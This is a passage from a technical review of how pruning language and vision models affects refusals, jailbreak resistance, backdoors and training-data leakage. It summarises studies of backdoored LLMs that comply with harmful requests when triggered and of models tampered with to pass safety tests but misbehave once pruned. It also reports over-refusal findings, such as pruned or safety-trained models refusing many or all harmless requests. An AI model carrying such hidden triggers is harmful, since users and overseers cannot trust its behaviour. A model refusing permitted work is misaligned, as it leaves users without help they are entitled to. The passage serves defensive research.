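Pruning can make a model refuse less often without making it more dangerous, because pruning may also damage the model's ability to give harmful help. Suppose a dense model refuses 90% of harmful requests and gives usable answers to 80% of the rest, so it provides harmful help for 8% of the requests. If the pruned model refuses 60% and gives usable answers to 20% of the rest, it also provides harmful help for 8%.

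Damage from pruning can look like an improvement in safety. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) found that a model's answers became less toxic at high pruning levels, and they suggest that the text may simply have become flatter and less coherent.

Lost ability doesn't explain why pruned models resisted jailbreaks better in Hasan and colleagues' tests. They counted incomplete or incorrect answers as successful jailbreaks, so only refusals could improve the result. Llama's MMLU score also fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% at 20% sparsity.

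A damaged model's refusals also need checking again after retraining, because retraining can restore its ability to answer without restoring its refusals. In the example above, retraining might bring the share of usable answers back to 80% while refusal stays at 60%. Harmful help would then rise from 8% to 32%. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* reports a similar result. Retraining a pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture without safety examples restored much of its ability to follow instructions and write structured output, but the model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97% before pruning.

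Results from the same model show why refusals of harmless requests matter. Before pruning, it refused 51% of the harmless prompts, which made it safe but often useless. After retraining without safety examples, it refused only 6%. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* also reports a balanced score, which averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The original model scored 73% and the retrained one 72%, although they behave very differently. When the retraining data included safety examples, the model went back to refusing more than half of the harmless prompts, because the examples came from the original model's answers.

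The programs that judge answers also make mistakes. UniComp used a small classifier to decide whether answers to jailbreak prompts were harmful. Von Rad and colleagues checked 13 of these decisions by hand and agreed with only eight. With so few examples, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 82%. The classifier marked a refusal as harmful because the model had written it with digits in place of letters, as instructed. It also marked some harmful answers as harmless when they had no punctuation. On direct misuse requests, its decision matched the human label in all 13 cases.

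Von Rad and colleagues argue that the classifier's mistakes affect comparisons between models less, because the same classifier judged them all. That is true only if the classifier makes mistakes equally often on each model's responses. Pruning weakens instruction following, so a pruned model may use the unusual format less often than the dense one, which would change the classifier's error rate.

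*What Breaks and What Comes Back* used a simpler judge, which searched the first 300 characters of each answer for 27 refusal phrases. An early version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. The corrected judge matched a human's labels on 92% of 240 answers, but it still could not distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense.

A sound test has to run the same prompts through the dense and pruned models. It should count refusals of direct harmful requests and of jailbreaks separately. It should also count refusals of harmless requests that use similar words, because a higher refusal rate could come from a safer model or from one that refuses everything. When a model answers a harmful request, the test should check whether the answer would help someone do harm, and compare this with the model's ability on harmless tasks. People should also check a sample of the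 judge's decisions for each model.

### Protecting refusals while pruning

One way to protect refusals would be to add harmful requests and suitable refusals to the calibration text, much as Proskurina and colleagues used paired sentences to limit stereotyped answers. Patel and colleagues instead protect parts of the model. They start from Probe Pruning, a structured method that chooses which channels to leave out for each batch of prompts. A channel is one number in a layer's input, together with the weights that multiply it.

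Their version compares the model's internal values on the current prompts with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the current prompts look more like the harmful ones, the method reserves up to 30% of the places for channels identified as important for safety and fills the rest by the usual importance score. Otherwise it prunes as usual.

With 30% of its channels removed, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 57% of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, compared with 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% when the channels were chosen at random. Patel and colleagues describe this as a 50% improvement, which is relative to Probe Pruning. The relative gain for Gemma-3-12B was only 13%.

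To check that the method doesn't just make the model refuse more of everything, they also measured how often the pruned Llama made the same decision as the dense one. The two agreed on 74% of prompts with this method, compared with 62% under Probe Pruning according to their table, or 58% according to their text. The protected model is closer to the original but still decides differently on about a quarter of the prompts. The method also protects only against the harmful prompts it recognizes.

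### Removing weights behind unsafe answers

Researchers can also prune a model to try to make it safer. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, suggest that models contain small subnetworks responsible for unsafe answers, which they call "tickets", a term borrowed from Frankle and Carbin. They collect safe and unsafe answers from the model and use an adapted form of Wanda's score to find weights that contribute much more to the unsafe ones. They then search through different sequences of removals, favouring those after which the model still predicts safe answers well but predicts unsafe ones badly, and stop once they have removed about 3% of the weights.

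The table shows results before and after pruning for three Mistral models. Quality is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion weights | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small, 23 billion weights | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

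Unsafe answers became much rarer, but Mistral-7B lost almost a point of quality and refused twice as many harmless requests. This loss of general performance is too large to call "negligible", as Si and colleagues do. Circuit breaking, another safety method in their comparison, eliminated unsafe answers from Mistral-7B but made it refuse every harmless request in the test. The gradual search matters, because removing 3% of the weights in one step lowered quality to 2.70 and still left 11.2% of answers unsafe. The method doesn't speed up inference, which took about 70 milliseconds both before and after pruning.

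Some of the improvement probably comes from extra refusals and not from a lost ability to give harmful answers. Si and colleagues found that the pruned model still recognized unsafe requests and had become more likely to refuse them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), pruning weights involved in harmful answers increased refusals in models with safety training and decreased them in models without it. When the models could no longer refuse, pruning no longer reduced harmful answers in Mistral-Instruct, but they remained rarer in Llama-Instruct, which suggests that pruning had removed part of that model's ability to give them.

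### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If refusal is fragile because it depends on few neurons, training could make it depend on more of them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do this by pruning the model temporarily. They start with a list of the neurons that matter most for refusal, switch off the most important ones, and train the rest of the model with DPO to refuse without them. They switch off more neurons at regular intervals until the whole list is off, then restore them all. The finished model has its original size and its old refusal neurons intact, along with others trained to produce refusals without them.

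Switching off all the neurons at once would remove most of the refusals and weaken the model's other abilities, which would make the retraining harder. When the neurons were switched off gradually, 2,000 examples were enough for the retraining, of which 1,000 were preference pairs about safety and 1,000 were ordinary or harmless requests.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models. The second and third columns below show how well an attack on the models' refusal neurons worked, on a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. They reran the attack from the beginning on each retrained model, so it could look for the new neurons too. The last two columns show the average share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled under ten kinds of rewording, such as role play or an appeal to authority.

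| Model | Neuron attack, before | After | Reworded requests fulfilled, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 68.8% | 27.2% |

The gain on reworded requests appeared even though the training data contained no such attacks. Some of it may come from the additional safety training itself, regardless of which neurons were switched off.

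Unlike Si and colleagues' method, this one hardly changed how often the models refused harmless requests. On 100 harmless XSTest prompts, refusals rose from 2% to 4% for Gemma, stayed at 4% for Llama-3.2-3B, and fell from 5% to 1% for Llama-3-8B and from 3% to 1% for Qwen. These results may be too favourable, because the training data included 150 other prompts from the same test. General ability also changed little. On HellaSwag, Gemma lost about 2 points and Llama-3-8B gained about 2.

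A developer could retrain a model this way before compressing it. Refusals that depend on more neurons might then survive Wanda or SparseGPT better, but resistance to a targeted attack doesn't guarantee this. The attack removes a few selected neurons, while Wanda at 50% sparsity removes half the weights in every neuron, including those that refusal newly depends on.

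## Can pruning remove hidden behaviour or protect training data?

Someone who controls part of a network's training can plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. In one attack on face recognition, the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identified everyone who wore them as the same person. It was still right on 97.8% of ordinary photographs. Pruning might help remove a backdoor even if the trigger is unknown, because the network may detect the trigger with neurons that ordinary photographs don't activate.

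### Neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2 for an ordinary image, and its constant is −2.5. The result is −0.5, which the network replaces with zero. If the trigger adds 4 to the sum, the neuron outputs 3.5, and later layers can turn that into the attacker's answer. Removing the neuron changes nothing for ordinary images but disables the backdoor.

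Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this idea:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average output.
2. Remove neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the quietest.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first neurons removed are idle on all inputs, so losing them has no effect. Further pruning disables the backdoor, and only later reduces accuracy on clean inputs. In the three networks tested, the backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has failed, and so has to keep pruning until accuracy on clean inputs falls.

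The table shows how often the trigger still worked. For speech, the trigger was a noise pattern that made the network label a spoken digit as the next digit up. For traffic signs, it was a sticky note, and any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
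| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove hidden behaviour because a neuron that outputs zero for every clean input also has zero gradients, so training on clean data never changes its weights. Combining pruning with fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 points.

Attackers who expect pruning can defeat it by making the backdoor depend on neurons that the network also uses for ordinary inputs. Against such an attack on the face network, pruning alone stopped the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning can change these neurons because they are active on clean data. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone works equally well against this attack, but in their own speech test it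 left the backdoor working 52% of the time. They also could not rule out a backdoor that survives both steps.

### Neurons that a small change switches on

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights and constants, instead of quiet ones. In the example above, raising the neuron's weights by 40% and shrinking its constant by 40% gives 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3. The neuron now fires on an ordinary image and pushes the network towards the attacker's answer without any trigger. When they made the most harmful changes of a given size to whole networks, backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones, and most of those errors gave the attacker's chosen label.

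Their method gives each neuron a number *m* between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m}\;\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

on clean data, where *w* holds the weights, *b* the constants, and δ and ξ the relative changes to them. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers *m* for neurons that do harm under the worst changes of up to ε, which was 40%. Wu and Wang then removed every neuron with *m* below 0.2, without any fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to find the values of *m*.

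One paper tested six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. On average, the trigger worked 98% of the time before any defence, 21% after Fine-Pruning and 1% after the paper's own method, which also reduced accuracy slightly less than Fine-Pruning did. Fine-Pruning did worst against a trigger of random noise blended into the image, which still worked 65% of the time.

How well Wu and Wang's method works depends heavily on its settings. With the same noise trigger, the attack still succeeded 0.5% of the time under the chosen settings, 65% when ε was only 10%, and 31% when ε was 40% but the program searched longer for the worst changes. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these rates, so Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a backdoor the defender knows. They found that the same settings worked against other attacks.

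### Backdoors in language models

Pruning has done less well as a defence for language models. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of choosing attention heads to remove. Despite the title, the model was BERT, a small language model, used here only to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were an unusual sentence structure and a biblical or poetic style, both harder to spot than a strange word.

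With the sentence-structure trigger, ordinary fine-tuning left 41.7% of negative sentences classified as positive. Removing the heads with the smallest gradients on clean data, then fine-tuning, lowered this to 31.7%. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning lowered it to 33.4%, and the gap between these two results is well within the variation between runs. For the style trigger, the best pruning method also only matched the higher learning rate, at about 28%, though it kept clean accuracy 1.5 points higher. Chapagain and colleagues give no error rate for a clean BERT on the same rewritten sentences, so some of the remaining errors may come from the rewriting rather than the backdoor.

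*CROW* (2024) includes tests on text-generating models with backdoors that made them refuse ordinary requests whenever the trigger appeared. The table gives the average success rate over five attacks. CROW, the paper's own method, briefly trains the model on 100 clean examples so that small changes to its input don't grow from layer to layer.

| Model | No defence | Magnitude pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
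| Llama 2 7B Chat | 84% | 63% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 90% | 67% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 85% | 58% | 2% |

Pruning was less dependable than the averages suggest. In the 13B model, it cut the success rate of one backdoor from 91% to 1% but left two others above 93%. Fine-tuning and quantization also removed the first backdoor, so it was probably easy to disrupt. Pruning also lowered Mistral's general helpfulness score from 5.2 to 2.8 out of 10, compared with 4.5 for CROW.

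Magnitude pruning is a poor test of the idea behind Fine-Pruning, because it ignores which neurons are inactive on clean data. Wanda would score any weight zero if its input is always zero on the calibration text, so it might remove more backdoors, but neither paper tested it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, ran more than 200 experiments and found existing defences "largely ineffective". *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits weights instead of pruning them, but its method assumes the defender already knows the trigger.

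Pruning can also bring out hidden behaviour. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that someone can tamper with a model before publishing it so that it passes safety tests but misbehaves once a user prunes it. Pruning can weaken refusals even in a model nobody has tampered with. Developers therefore have to test the pruned model and can't rely on results for the dense one.

Such a test can still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 2 13B Chat that made it comply with harmful requests. It complied with 10% of them on average without the trigger, about the same as the original model, and with 90% when the trigger was present.

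### Was this record in the training data?

A model can also reveal information about the people in its training data. In membership inference, an attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, an attacker who correctly identifies a patient's file as training data learns that patient's diagnosis. Attackers can often tell because networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones.

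Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Against Membership Inference Attack*, proposed pruning as a defence. A network with fewer weights has less room to memorize individual examples, so its outputs on training data should look more like its outputs on new data. They pruned networks during training, tried several levels of sparsity, and kept the one at which an attack did worst. If an attacker who guesses is right 50% of the time, these are the changes:

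| Network and data | Attack accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 67.0% → 53.4% | 99.3% → 99.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 67.6% → 58.6% | 64.8% → 66.9% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 66.2% → 62.7% | 64.1% → 57.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.2% → 61.3% | 69.8% → 69.3% |

Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, found the opposite when they tested 255 pruned networks. Attacks usually succeeded more often on a pruned network than on the original when the two were about equally accurate. The researchers removed 50% to 90% of the weights, and their data included photographs, hospital records and shopping histories.

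Fine-tuning explains part of the disagreement. Yuan and Zhang trained each network, pruned it, and then fine-tuned it on the same records, which can raise confidence more for those records than for new ones. Suppose a network's average confidence in the right answer is 95% on training records and 90% on new ones. If pruning and fine-tuning change these to 97% and 87%, the gap doubles from 5 to 10 points, and an attacker can more easily tell training records from new ones. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, chose the sparsity that gave the attacker the least advantage.

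The two papers also model the attacker differently. Wang and colleagues used a general attack network that takes a record, its label and the model's output as input. Yuan and Zhang's attacker trains and prunes stand-in networks to learn how pruned networks respond to training records and to new ones. The attacker also adds a little noise to each record and measures how much the output changes. This attack worked even when the attacker didn't know the pruning method or the sparsity. A defence that works against a general attack may therefore fail against one designed for pruned networks.

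Yuan and Zhang's main comparison probably overstates the increase, because they used their new attack on the pruned networks but an older one on the originals. However, the confidence gap, which doesn't depend on the attack, also widened in most of their settings. They reduced the leakage by changing the fine-tuning so that the network's outputs for different examples stayed closer together.

Neither paper tested one-shot pruning of language models. Wanda and SparseGPT don't retrain on the private records, so one cause of the extra leakage is absent. Membership inference is also harder against language models trained only on a huge, general collection of text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested attacks on models with up to 1 billion weights, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.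 The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random training text above a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Can the model still recite the text?

*Bits and Memories* (2026) distinguishes knowing that a document was in the training data from getting the model to reproduce it. The usual test for reproduction gives the model the first *k* tokens of a training passage, has it choose the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the continuation matches the passage exactly.

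Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, ran this test on 5,000 passages with the Pythia models, whose training data is public. After magnitude pruning removed 35% or 45% of Pythia-12B's weights, the share of recited passages fell from 2.2% to 1.4% on average, while perplexity rose from 7.4 to 8.2. Pruning only the attention layers lowered the share to 0.8% but raised perplexity to 10.8. The results for small models are less reliable. For the unpruned 410-million-weight model, the paper reports a recited share of about 1.5% in one set of tables and 0.5% in another, a difference larger than the average effect of pruning. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that pruning protects against membership inference, but they measured only recitation.

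Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, got better results with a more selective method. They trained an on-off switch for each attention head and left the weights unchanged. The training rewarded switching heads off as long as the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, this removed 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of passages the model reproduced from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced the count further, to about 330, but it also raised perplexity to 147, which means the model could barely predict any text, including the passages it had memorised.

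The improved perplexity doesn't show that general ability survived, because the switches were tuned to Wikipedia text. The count of passages also exaggerates how much memorised text the model lost. A single wrong token removes a passage from the count, so a model that gets each token right 95% of the time would reproduce only 19% of 32-token passages. And since the test used only passages that the dense model had reproduced, the count could only go down. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts or other ways of choosing tokens might still recover the text.

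Models fine-tuned on private records leak more, but researchers can look for the neurons responsible. In *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train a second model on the same records with the names replaced, compare the two models' internal values, and remove neurons that increase the difference mainly when a real name is present. After they removed 1.6% of Gemma-2-2B's neurons, an attacker could extract 59 names from one dataset, down from 474. After random pruning, the attacker could still extract 489. Removing between 0.8% and 3.2% of the neurons also lowered the AUC of a membership attack from 0.95 to between 0.73 and 0.83, which is still much better than guessing.

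The damage to text prediction varied widely. Gemma's perplexity on new text from two datasets changed by no more than 16%, but perplexity rose more than twelvefold for Llama-3.2-1B trained on restaurant and shop reviews. The pruning targeted people's names and hardly reduced the leakage of places and organizations. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also warn that removed information may resurface after further fine-tuning or quantization.

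Image generators provide direct evidence that pruning can hide memorized data without erasing it. In *Finding DoRI* (2025), pruned generators no longer reproduced memorized pictures when given the original captions. But they did reproduce them when the researchers replaced the caption's internal representation with numbers optimized to bring a picture back.
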